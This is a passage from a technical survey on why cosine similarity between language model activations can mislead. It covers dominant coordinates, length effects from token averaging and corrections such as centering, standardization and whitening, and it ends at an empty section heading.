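Bommasani and colleagues (2020) had found that similarities in the final layers had little or no correlation with human ratings, which suggested that models discard word meaning as they prepare to predict the next word. After correction, the late layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers, and sometimes better. The apparent loss of meaning was therefore largely an artefact of raw cosine. The evidence covers only word meaning averaged over many sentences, so it doesn't show that late layers keep everything that middle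 layers represent.

### The same problem in newer models

In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) studied how six models represent negation in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, and found a similar gap between cosine similarity and behaviour. For each language, they subtracted the average activations for affirmative sentences from those for matching negative sentences. Adding the resulting direction to a model's activations during translation could insert a "not", and subtracting it could remove one.

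In Gemma-3-4B, the directions for different languages had an average cosine of 0.960, mostly because of one coordinate out of thousands, which held between 85.5 and 92.6 percent of each direction's squared length. Setting that coordinate to zero lowered the average cosine to 0.643. The formula for a single large coordinate accounts for the difference. With a share of about 0.89 in both vectors, it gives 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.643, or about 0.96. Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern, with the average falling from 0.965 to 0.673.

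Deleting the coordinate from the directions changed the translation success rate by an average of only 0.4 percentage points in Gemma-3-4B and 0.5 in Gemma-3-12B. However, Nguyen and colleagues also rescaled the shortened directions to their original length, which roughly tripled the other coordinates. This increase could have made up for some of what the deletion removed, so deleting the coordinate without rescaling would have been a cleaner test.

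In the smaller Gemma-3-1B, deleting the largest coordinate had the opposite effect, raising the average cosine from 0.540 to 0.642. That coordinate accounted for 52.7 percent of the squared length in one language and only 0.2 percent in another, so it lengthened some vectors without making them more similar. In the Qwen and Llama models, the deletion changed the average by at most 0.002. A raw cosine of 0.96 in Gemma-3-4B therefore reflects about the same agreement across languages as 0.68 in Qwen3-4B.

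Dominant coordinates can also make a cosine unstable. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares safety-related directions in a base model and models derived from it. For one derived model, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which part of the data was used. The authors therefore rescaled both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations and did not interpret the raw cosines.

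Standardization can make a large difference to inner products too. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for detecting answers that a model knows but conceals. In Gemma-3, standardizing the activations raised the method's recognition score from 0.389 to 0.735.

### Cosine compared with rank-based measures

Another option is to leave the vectors alone and replace cosine. *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* (2019) points out that cosine equals Pearson correlation when each vector's values average zero. Pearson correlation is sensitive to outliers, so the paper recommends rank correlation for vectors with extreme values. Under rank correlation, the largest value in a vector counts the same whether it is 3 or 3,000. If the vectors have 768 coordinates, a coordinate that ranks first in both contributes only about 0.004 to their rank correlation.

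Parupudi tested this idea most broadly, with nineteen similarity measures, nineteen text encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs covering graded similarity, paraphrases and logical inference. Each measure's score was the rank correlation between its similarity values and the human labels. Parupudi split the encoders by whether a single coordinate held more than 1 percent of the variance, which gave nine concentrated encoders and ten even ones.

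With cosine, the concentrated encoders scored 0.324 on average and the even ones 0.602. The table gives the average change from replacing cosine with another measure.

| Measure | Concentrated encoders | Even encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Canberra distance | +0.051 | −0.004 |
| Bray–Curtis similarity | +0.039 | −0.001 |
| Manhattan distance | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.006 | 0.000 |
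| Chebyshev distance | −0.115 | −0.042 |
| Dot product | −0.152 | −0.019 |

The measures that improved are those that limit the influence of large coordinates. Manhattan (L1) distance adds up the absolute differences |uᵢ − vᵢ|, so a difference ten times as large counts ten times as much, rather than a hundred times, as in squared Euclidean distance. Canberra distance divides each difference by |uᵢ| + |vᵢ|, so no coordinate can add more than 1. Chebyshev distance, which uses only the largest difference, was among the worst.

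On the even encoders, choosing the best of the five leading alternatives to cosine for each encoder and dataset gained only 0.001 on average. These encoders include multilingual-E5-large, which has a high random-pair cosine, so a large common offset did not by itself give the alternatives an advantage. Across all nineteen encoders, the gain from the best alternative had a correlation of 0.95 with the variance share of the most variable coordinate (0.91 without GPT-2, the most extreme case) and 0.69 with the random-pair cosine.

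*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) makes a broader case for using the order of the coordinates. Its measure, recos, divides the inner product of two vectors by the largest value that reordering their entries could produce, or by the most negative value if the inner product is negative. Recos equals 1 whenever the coordinates of both vectors have the same rank order. It beat cosine in 71 of 77 combinations of model and dataset, but the average gain was 0.29 points on a 100-point scale, or about 0.003 on Parupudi's scale.

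That is small enough to be consistent with Parupudi's finding that the choice of measure hardly matters on nearly isotropic encoders, although Ai did not sort the models by anisotropy. Recos also handles rogue dimensions poorly, because it uses the actual values rather than their ranks. A coordinate that is by far the largest in both vectors dominates both the inner product and its divisor, so the score stays close to 1.

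Parupudi also tested whether the dominant directions cause cosine's weakness by deleting the top ten principal components from every encoder. On the concentrated encoders, cosine's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the best alternative's advantage over cosine shrank by 87 percent. Deleting ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10 percent. On the even encoders, deleting the top ten components lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so those components held some useful information.

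Repairing the vectors therefore helped more than replacing cosine similarity with rank correlation, which reached only about 0.377 on the original vectors. In Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison with human ratings, ranking also often helped less than standardization. But neither remedy closed the gap to the even encoders, most of which had been trained specifically to give similar sentences similar vectors. Parupudi's tests consist mainly of short English texts, so the gains may differ in size for long documents or comparisons between languages.

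## Why averaging over tokens makes longer inputs look more alike

Comparisons of whole texts usually start by averaging each text's token vectors. If the token vectors share an offset, averages over more tokens have higher cosine similarity to each other, even when the texts have nothing in common. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derived this effect and argued that it undermines claims that language models "think in English" or route code through Python. The effect is real, but their case against those claims is weaker, partly because most of the papers they criticize rest on other evidence.

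### Why the cosine rises with length

Suppose each token vector is a common offset μ plus random noise that is independent across tokens and has variance σ² in each of d dimensions. Averaging n tokens leaves μ unchanged, but the noise partly cancels, so its typical length falls from σ√d to σ√d/√n.

Now take two unrelated texts with m and n tokens. In a high-dimensional space, their noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to μ, so the inner product of the two averages stays near ‖μ‖² at any length. The squared lengths of the averages are about ‖μ‖² + σ²d/m and ‖μ‖² + σ²d/n, and both shrink as the texts get longer. Dividing gives

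expected cosine ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖²

The cosine rises because there is less noise in the denominator, not because longer texts share more content.

Mitra and Kumar tested the formula on random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, with an offset of length 10 and σ = 1. This makes ρ about 41, so two 100-token inputs have an expected cosine of 0.71. Pairing a 100-token input with a 30-token one would give about 0.55, and with a 333-token one about 0.79. These two pairs have the same length ratio, 0.3, but different cosines, so the effect also depends on whether the second input is shorter or longer.

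### The size of the offset

Mitra and Kumar write that the effect grows in proportion to anisotropy, which they identify with ρ. But the offset is in the denominator of ρ, so ρ shrinks as the offset grows. The table shows what their formula gives for offsets of different lengths, with the same noise as in their test.

| Length of offset | Cosine of two single tokens | Two 100-token texts | Two 200-token texts | Increase from 100 to 200 tokens |
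|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.379 | 0.550 | 0.171 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.709 | 0.830 | 0.121 |
| 64 | 0.500 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 192 | 0.900 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Averaging raises the cosine most when the offset is moderate, because the cosine stays at 0 without an offset and is already close to 1 with a very large one. Mitra and Kumar describe transformers as having an offset much longer than the noise, but their test uses an offset of length 10 and noise of length 64 per token.

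The same confusion affects their explanation of a result for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Averaging over tokens produced almost no length effect in CLIP. They attributed this to low anisotropy and therefore a small ρ, but low anisotropy means a large ρ. They also compared captions of varying length with one fixed image of random noise, whereas the formula assumes that both inputs share the same offset.

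### The same text at different lengths

Real tokens are not independent, so the formula should be tested on real text. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. As the excerpts grew from 10 to 150 words, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968 in DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 in BGE. In a third encoder, mpnet, the average stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no clear trend.

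If the noise were independent across words, a cosine of 0.904 at 10 words would rise to about 0.993 at 150. DeBERTa's cosine rises more slowly, probably because the words of a comment share a topic and style, so their differences from the offset do not cancel as fast. The length effect between long texts can therefore be larger in a strongly anisotropic model than in the table.

An effect of this size can create a false trend. An earlier study by Liu reported that comments by conservative users became more alike after late 2022, by 0.0081 in average cosine. The increase from cutting the same comments to different lengths is eight times as large. The conservative users' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then levelled off. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81 percent of the reported difference between conservatives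 and liberals remained.

Subtracting the overall mean did not remove DeBERTa's length effect. After subtraction, the average cosine fell from 0.337 for 10-word comments to 0.026 at 40 words, then rose to 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments have different means, so subtracting a single vector cannot center both. Comparing texts of similar length avoids this problem.

Longer inputs can also look more alike for reasons other than averaging. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) reports that the cosine similarity between "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42 when the researchers lengthened the questions by repeating them. Repetition adds no new content to average over, so the token vectors must have changed, for instance because attention mixes them differently in a longer input.

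Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that the variety of a text's content matters more than its length. In their analysis, if k sentence vectors of length 1 have an average cosine of c to one another, their average has length √((1 + (k − 1)c)/k). For ten sentences, that is 0.91 if c is 0.8 and 0.32 if c is 0. Averaging therefore shortens the vector only a little for a repetitive text but a lot for a varied one, so two texts with the same number of tokens can differ in how far averaging pulls them toward the offset.

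### Length and "Python proximity"

Mitra and Kumar looked for the length effect in four code models, using 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They defined Python proximity as the similarity between the Python solution and a solution in another language, minus that language's average similarity to the remaining languages. They tested how well the length ratio, the shorter token count divided by the longer, predicted Python proximity. The ratio alone explained 72 percent of the variance in CodeLlama-7B, 75 percent in its Python version, 67 percent in CodeLlama-13B and 52 percent in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The depth of the code's syntax tree and the share of tokens in common explained almost no additional variance.

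They argue that Python solutions look more similar to the others because they are short, but the formula implies that shortness lowers similarity. With ρ at 41, the expected cosine is 0.75 between a 100-token Python solution and a 150-token Java solution, and 0.79 between 150-token solutions in Java and Go. Shortness therefore makes Python look like an outlier, and this effect disappears as its length approaches that of the other languages. The positive relation between length ratio and Python proximity is consistent with this.

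The percentages measure only the variation in Python proximity from problem to problem. Length may explain that variation, but it cannot explain why Python would look like a hub on average.

Differences in length may also reflect real differences in content. A Java solution three times as long as the Python one may do the task differently. The same applies to Mitra and Kumar's comparison of translated sentences in Mistral-7B, where the length ratio explained 23 percent of the variance in cosine similarity for 442 English–French pairs and 33 percent for 428 English–German pairs. A translation much longer or shorter than its source may be less faithful. Liu and Shu's shortened comments are better evidence of a length effect because both versions come from the same text.

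### What the switch to CKA shows

Mitra and Kumar repeated the CodeLlama-7B analysis with linear CKA, which compares the inner products among one input's tokens with those among the other's. The standardized length coefficient changed from +0.86 to −0.37, and the explained variance fell from 72 to 13 percent. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained less than 1 percent of the variance in CKA. They concluded that Python's apparent special role comes from the metric.

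The change of sign is hard to interpret because switching from cosine to CKA also changed which tokens were compared. Cosine used all the tokens, but CKA needs matched rows, so Mitra and Kumar kept only tokens that occur in both inputs. With a third measure, the RV coefficient, they got a length coefficient of +0.51. Linear CKA and the RV coefficient are the same quantity on the same centered data, so their opposite signs must come from how the study computed them.

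Mitra and Kumar also misstate why CKA should be immune to the offset. They write that it is invariant to every invertible linear map and that shifting the data is such a map. Linear CKA is invariant only to rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, and a shift is not a linear map. Centering would remove the offset, but their formula has no centering step. They also write elsewhere that linear CKA is not translation-invariant, which contradicts their argument here.

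Mitra and Kumar claim that real convergence between languages is nearly complete, based on average CKA scores of 0.9997 for both language pairs in Mistral-7B. Without centering, a large offset pushes CKA toward 1 for any two inputs. Even with centering, CKA can exceed 0.999 whatever the other tokens look like if the matched tokens include a start marker with a massive activation, because the marker's vector is the same in every text and far longer than the others. Mitra and Kumar don't state whether they excluded such a marker, and some pairs may have had as few as three matched tokens, which can also inflate the score, so the 0.9997 average is not good evidence of convergence.

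Massive activations might also explain why CodeLlama-13B had an average CKA of 0.997 and CodeLlama-7B only 0.650. Both started from Llama 2 models, and only the 7B Llama 2 model has a second token with massive activations, the first full stop or line break. If this second massive activation falls on a matched token in the Python solution but not in the Java solution, CKA drops to about 0.5 regardless of the other tokens. Repeating the analysis without the tokens that have massive activations would test this guess.

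### What the pivot claims rest on

Mitra and Kumar name four papers as relying on averaged vectors and cosine, but the two about English rely mainly on other methods. In one of these, *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 models tasks such as translating a French word into Chinese. At each layer, they applied the model's final prediction step to the last token's vector, a technique called the logit lens. In the middle layers, the English word for the answer was more probable than the Chinese one, which overtook it only near the end. The method does not average over tokens, so the length effect cannot explain the result. Wendler and colleagues proposed that the model works with concepts biased toward English, not that it translates into English first.

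In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) applied the logit lens to whole sentences in four other models. When the models wrote Mandarin, the share of words whose English equivalent appeared in the decoded layers ranged from 41 percent in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, to 71 percent in Gemma-2-27B. Schut and colleagues also steered the models toward topics by adding vectors to their activations, and vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors from the output language. They used cosine only in a side analysis, which found a similarity of about 0.8 between steering vectors for the same topic in different languages. These vectors are differences between activations, so a common offset cancels, but a single coordinate could still dominate them, as in Gemma-3.

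*The Latin Substrate* (2026) treats the logit lens as showing what researchers can decode from a layer, not what causes the output. Activation patching gives more direct evidence of causes, because researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and check whether the output changes. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used both methods and found that they mostly agreed. Middle layers first favoured English and other widely used languages in Latin script. When the target language was Russian or Chinese, its script emerged later.

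Mitra and Kumar's reference list gives titles that do not match for the two papers on code, but the authors, year and topic point to the following two. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, used the cosine of averaged, uncentered vectors to find the layers where the same program looks most alike across languages. Anisotropy can distort this comparison because the offset can vary from layer to layer. However, Diera and colleagues also found the clearest shared content at middle to late layers after centering the vectors, matching programs by length and subtracting the similarity of unrelated programs.

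Yin and colleagues also disabled neurons that mattered mainly for Python. In Llama-3.1-8B, this hurt performance in the other four languages more than disabling the same number of random neurons did, and JavaScript's score fell by 78 percent. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it hurt all four less than disabling random neurons did. This is evidence against a general route through Python, but it isn't conclusive because the selection excluded neurons that mattered about equally for several languages.

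*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used cosine only to check whether a program's translation was closer to it than any other program was. All the programs compared come from the same two languages, so a general difference in length between the languages largely cancels out. C# aligned best with the other languages overall, and Python aligned with few of them. The logit lens showed mostly English words in the middle layers, followed by keywords from several programming languages. These results support a bias toward English but not a pivot through Python.

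Diera and colleagues provide a better test of length's effect than the switch to CKA, because they kept cosine and changed the data. The average solution in their full dataset was 279 characters long in Python and 1,705 in Rust. Before they matched lengths, a language's similarity to English descriptions closely followed its average program length in two of the three models, with rank correlations of up to 0.88 in CodeLlama and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder. Matching lengths cut the ratio between the longest and shortest language averages from 6.1 to 1.6 but kept only 23 percent of the Rust solutions.

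They then tested whether any language works well as an intermediate step. They rotated the vectors of two other languages into a candidate's space and checked whether solutions to the same problem still matched. When matching programming languages to each other, six candidates performed about equally well, and Python came tenth of eleven. When matching English descriptions to code, Ruby came first and Python second. Python therefore seems to be close to English rather than central among programming languages. This could help explain why models asked for code in another language sometimes answer in Python, a tendency that Diera and colleagues cite from earlier work. Their test imposes the intermediate step, so it cannot show which intermediate language, if any, a model uses when it writes code.

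## Corrections: centering, standardizing, removing components and whitening

Matching texts by length leaves dominant directions in place. Researchers reduce the influence of these directions by transforming the vectors before computing cosine similarity. The usual corrections weight the same directions differently, so the cosine between two inputs can be positive under one correction and negative under another. The network's outputs don't determine which correction is right, because many different internal coordinates can produce the same outputs.

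### One pair under each correction

Suppose a layer has three coordinates, with this mean μ and covariance matrix Σ (semicolons separate the rows):

μ = (20, 5, 0)

Σ = [49, 22, 0; 22, 16, 0; 0, 0, 1]

PC1 points along (2, 1, 0) and has a variance of 60, or 91 percent of the total. The second component points along (1, −2, 0) and has a variance of 5. The third component is the third coordinate, with a variance of 1.

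The two vectors to compare are u = (27, 6, 1) and v = (23, 9, 1). Subtracting the mean leaves x = (7, 1, 1) and y = (3, 4, 1). Their projections have the same sign on the first principal component (PC1), opposite signs on the second and the same value on the third. In the table, σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i, and q₁ is the unit vector along PC1.

| Correction | Transformed vector | Cosine of the pair | Largest component's share of variance |
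|---|---|---|---|
| None | u | 0.99 | 91% |
| Centering | x = u − μ | 0.71 | 91% |
| Standardization | xᵢ / σᵢ in each coordinate | 0.79 | 60% |
| Removal of PC1 | x − (q₁ · x) q₁ | −0.67 | 83% |
| Whitening | Σ^(−1/2) x | 0.20 | 33% |
| Ranking | rank of each uᵢ within u | 1.00 (rank correlation) | not applicable |

### Centering and skipping tokens

Centering leaves the covariance unchanged, so in the example PC1 still contributes 30 to the centered inner product, while PC2 contributes −5 and PC3 contributes 1.

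Centering each group separately removes offsets that differ between groups, such as those of Liu and Shu's short and long comments, but it also removes any real difference between the groups' averages. Centering a handful of vectors on their own mean creates negative cosines. For example, if four centered vectors have equal length, their average pairwise cosine is −1/3, whatever they represent.

Massive activations can make centering add an offset instead of removing one. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's vector has a length of about 2,970, compared with the earlier estimate of roughly 32 for an ordinary token. In texts of 128 tokens, the first token alone shifts the mean by about 23. Subtracting that mean gives every ordinary token the same offset of length 23, which is enough to raise the cosine between a random pair of tokens from 0 to about a third.

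Skipping the tokens with massive activations avoids this, but it leaves outliers that occur at most tokens. A rule such as "drop the first token" can also miss massive activations at full stops or line breaks, and it discards a real word if the model has no start marker. Dropping every token whose vector is far longer than the median would catch massive activations at any position.

Scaling every vector to length 1 before computing the mean also helps, because a very long vector then counts no more than any other. Scaling after centering is too late, since the long vectors have already moved the mean. Without centering, scaling doesn't change the cosine of two vectors, because cosine already divides by their lengths. Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021) were surprised to find in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* that scaling changed nothing on word similarity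 and analogy tasks. They scaled the vector for each occurrence of a word before averaging, so scaling could only have changed how much each occurrence counted in the word's average.

### Standardization and ranking

Standardization scales down the high-variance rogue dimensions that centering leaves in place, but it rescales each coordinate separately, so it doesn't remove correlations between them. If a dominant direction is spread evenly over all the coordinates, they all have the same variance, and standardization leaves every centered cosine unchanged.

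Standardizing also amplifies coordinates that barely vary. In the example, the third coordinate accounts for 4 percent of the inner product after centering and 60 percent after standardization. The two vectors agree on that coordinate, so the cosine rises from 0.71 to 0.79. If the coordinate held only noise, that increase would be meaningless.

Sajjad and colleagues also tried min-max scaling, which rescales each coordinate to range from 0 to 1. It did worse than the raw vectors, probably because it makes every value nonnegative, which creates a new common offset. Combining standardization with top-component removal worked best on their word tasks, which makes sense because standardization adjusts coordinates while component removal deletes directions.

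Ranking uses only the coordinates within each vector, so it needs no estimate of the mean or covariance. But an offset common to all vectors can determine the order of those coordinates. In the example, the offset puts the coordinates of both vectors in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. The effect is less extreme with hundreds of coordinates. If the coordinates' means vary about as much as each coordinate varies across inputs, unrelated vectors have a rank correlation of about 0.5. Centering before ranking prevents this.

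### Top-component removal

Removing the top k principal components from a centered vector x leaves

x − (q₁ · x) q₁ − … − (qₖ · x) qₖ

Mu and Viswanath recommend setting k, the number of components removed, to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions, though the best value depends on the vectors and the task. They found that the top two components largely encoded word frequency, which is a good reason to remove them when comparing meanings, but not when word frequency matters to the comparison. Removing components raised GloVe's scores on six of seven word-similarity datasets but lowered its score on the other, RG65, from 76.96 to 74.36.

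Removing the top k components deletes component k entirely but leaves component k + 1 at full weight, even if their variances are almost equal. In the example, deleting PC1 makes the second component dominant, with 83 percent of the remaining variance.

The formula in Mu and Viswanath's algorithm also appears to contain a mistake. It subtracts the mean from the vector but computes the projections from the uncentered vector, which leaves a constant offset along the directions it is supposed to remove. In the example, this formula gives a cosine of 0.98 instead of −0.67. Sajjad and colleagues reprint it unchanged, while *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) uses the centered vector throughout. The offset is harmless only if the mean has little length along the removed directions.

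### Whitening

Whitening rescales the centered vectors so that every direction has a variance of 1. If the columns of Q are the principal components and Λ is the diagonal matrix of their variances, the two common versions are

PCA whitening: Λ^(−1/2) Qᵀ x

ZCA whitening: Q Λ^(−1/2) Qᵀ x = Σ^(−1/2) x

ZCA whitening rotates the result back toward the original coordinates. Rotation doesn't change angles, so both versions give a cosine of 0.20 in the example. The choice matters only for measures that depend on individual coordinates, such as ranking.

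Whitening's main danger is that it gives low-variance noise the same weight as signal. Suppose 10 of 100 directions hold signal, with a variance of 10 in each, and the other 90 hold independent noise, with a variance of 0.1 in each. Two inputs with identical signal then have a cosine of about 0.92 after centering and 0.10 after whitening.

But a low-variance direction isn't necessarily noise. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) reports that in all 17 models tested, concept directions overlapped less with the high-variance directions than matched random directions did. In most of the models tested on English, however, syntax lay in the high-variance directions. Whitening may therefore improve a comparison of concepts but weaken a comparison of grammar in the same model.

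### The data behind the mean and covariance

Every correction except ranking depends on the data used to estimate it. Mu and Viswanath compute their components from the whole vocabulary, whereas an earlier method by Arora and colleagues (2017) takes the top direction from the sentences under test. In a collection of headlines, that direction may encode what news articles have in common, so deleting it would remove part of the content. Estimating from running text instead of a word list gives frequent words more influence. Sajjad and colleagues limited their influence by using at most 200 occurrences of each word.

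Small samples cause worse problems. N centered vectors span at most N − 1 directions, so with fewer samples than dimensions the covariance matrix has no inverse. If an analyst whitens only the directions that vary, and the centered vectors span N − 1 of them, every pair of vectors has a cosine of exactly −1/(N − 1). With 500 sentences in 768 dimensions, that cosine would be about −0.002, and a sentence would be no more similar to its paraphrase than to any other sentence.

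*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a related result by Kornblith and colleagues (2019) for comparing whole models. If the representations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a similarity score that stays the same under any invertible linear map generally cannot distinguish one set of representations from another.

Shrinkage makes the covariance matrix invertible by mixing the estimate with a more stable matrix. Rudman and Eickhoff (2024), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, give two versions:

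Σ̂ + ζI

(1 − ζ) Σ̂ + ζ Σ_S

Here Σ̂ is the estimate from the small sample, I is the identity matrix, Σ_S comes from a larger sample, and ζ sets the amount of shrinkage. They tested shrinkage on artificial data with 768 dimensions and a true IsoScore of 0.86. Without shrinkage, a sample of 700 points would give a score of about 0.44, because sampling error makes the estimated variances more uneven than the true ones. Shrinkage made the estimates much more stable.

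The amount of shrinkage also affects the result. In the example, adding 5 to every variance before whitening changes the cosine from 0.20 to 0.11. When the added amount, ζ, is very large, whitening has almost the same effect on cosine as centering alone.

### Same outputs, different cosines

Suppose the next layer multiplies a hidden vector h by a weight matrix W. Replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D, leaves the output unchanged because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, calls this a gauge freedom, a physics term for a change of description that leaves everything observable the same. Standardization and whitening are changes of this kind, apart from the step of subtracting the mean. A network's weights could therefore be adjusted to use whitened coordinates without changing its outputs.

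Cain inserted such transformations into two small image classifiers without changing their predictions. The cosine between two images changed by 0.13 on average in a digit classifier and by 0.05 in an object classifier. Cain reports that about 28 percent of the ten nearest neighbors changed in the digit classifier, but this overstates the change. The overlap score of 0.72 divides the number of shared neighbors by the number of images that appear in either list, so about 8.4 of the 10 neighbors stayed the same. Under a stronger transformation of the object classifier, the single nearest neighbor changed for about 37 percent of the images.

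Cain proposes whitening as a standard choice of coordinates, but defines the covariance without subtracting the mean. In the example, this uncentered whitening gives a cosine of 0.64 instead of 0.20. The difference is usually smaller in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a common offset makes up only a tiny part of each whitened vector.

Training can also leave the scale of each coordinate undetermined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear recommender models, which predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of two learned vectors. With one common penalty on large weights, a coordinate of the user vectors can be multiplied by any nonzero number, and the same coordinate of the item vectors divided by it, without changing the predictions or the training objective. In a model with as many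 dimensions as items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero.

A second common penalty restricts the user and item vectors separately, which makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues point out that unique cosines aren't necessarily good measures of meaning. They suggest training on cosine directly or comparing items in the original data space.

These results don't make every cosine in a transformer arbitrary. Normalization usually divides each residual stream vector by its length or something close to it. Stretching one coordinate changes that length by a different amount for each token, so adjusting the weights that follow generally can't undo the change. Rotating the vectors preserves their lengths, but it also preserves the cosines between them.

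The freedom is much greater for the queries and keys inside attention. Yao and colleagues show that in standard attention, any invertible change to the queries can be canceled by a matching change to the keys, with no effect on the residual stream. Rotary position encoding, a common way of marking word order, restricts this freedom, but cosines can still change. As a result, KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting stored keys according to their cosine similarity, could delete different tokens in two equivalent versions of a model.

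Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model. But they argue that researchers must show the geometry is stable across training runs before drawing broader conclusions from it.

### A metric from the output vocabulary

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) tried to find a principled choice of metric in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The model scores a possible next word with the inner product λ · γ, where λ represents the context and γ is the word's output vector. A matching change to the context vectors can cancel any invertible linear change to the output vectors, so the predictions don't determine the metric.

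Their principle is that concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of English or French with male or female. Park and colleagues assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its language says almost nothing about its gender. From this they derive a family of metrics and choose the simplest, the causal inner product:

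⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. The formula is equivalent to whitening the output vectors and taking the ordinary inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses this form to compare concepts across languages. The principle leaves as many free parameters as dimensions, and Park and colleagues say they have no rule for setting them.

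Using this metric is different from whitening a model's activations. Keeping the predictions the same requires the opposite change to the context vectors, so their inner product becomes λᵀ Cov(γ) λ′, which gives more weight to the directions in which the output vectors vary most. If Cov(γ) equals the example's Σ, the cosine between x and y is 0.20 when they are differences between output vectors and 0.97 when they are differences between context vectors.

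The evidence for the causal inner product is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) found that features learned from a model's output vectors had no coherent meaning without this whitening, though it supports this mainly with examples. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that ordinary Euclidean geometry also captures part of the semantic structure in LLaMA-2.

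*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles appear almost everywhere, including where the theory doesn't predict them. Whitening makes this likely, because a random pair of whitened vectors of similar length in n dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√n in magnitude, or 0.016 for n = 4,096, whatever the model has learned. Right angles between independent concepts are therefore weak evidence for the theory unless related concepts keep clearly higher cosines.

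*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested related concepts with a later method that whitens the activations themselves. In two reasoning models, the results imply cosines of only about 0.08 to 0.10 between mathematical concepts and their parent concepts, compared with 0.02 between unrelated concepts. The paper's other way of estimating concept vectors also failed to recover which concept contained which, so whitening may not be the cause of the failure.

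Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that no single flat geometry is enough. They measure the distance between two context vectors by how much the predicted word probabilities differ. For small changes, this means weighting directions by the covariance of the output vectors under the model's current prediction. This covariance changes with the context, so a single whitening matrix is at best an average over contexts.

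### Evidence that dominant directions can be useful

Many corrections are based on the assumption that a more isotropic space is better. Rudman and Eickhoff tested this by fine-tuning BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine language tasks, with a term in the training objective that raised or lowered isotropy. Lowering it beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, tied in one and did worse in five. The average gain was only about 0.35 points, and part of it may come from the extra settings they tuned for their method. Raising isotropy generally hurt performance, and the extra tuning doesn't explain that.

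A likely reason is that a good classifier pulls examples of the same class together and pushes the classes apart, which creates high variance along the directions that separate them. Whitening reduces the variance along those directions. The experiments show that a dominant direction can hold the information a task needs. However, they changed how the models were trained, so they don't show that correcting a trained model's representations makes comparisons worse.

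Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Hacking*, tested several corrections on a score for comparing whole models. The score is higher when the representations take up less volume:

compression = −½ (log λ₁ + … + log λₙ)

Across 18 models, the score's rank correlation with average benchmark performance was 0.482 without correction. Whitening lowered it slightly to 0.472, a standard form of shrinkage left it at 0.482, and removing the top components lowered it to 0.110. Zang and colleagues' correction, which replaces each variance λᵢ with 0.1λᵢ + 0.9λ₁, raised it to 0.965.

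The whitening result is weak evidence that corrections leave relations between models unchanged. Exact whitening makes every variance 1 and every model's score 0, so any remaining correlation must come from details such as regularization. The 0.965 result also needs a different explanation from the one Zang and colleagues propose, the removal of anisotropy. Their correction puts every variance between 0.9λ₁ and λ₁, so the score depends almost entirely on the largest variance and the number of dimensions. The score may predict performance well because it reflects the variance along the dominant direction and the model's width.

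### When corrections agree or disagree

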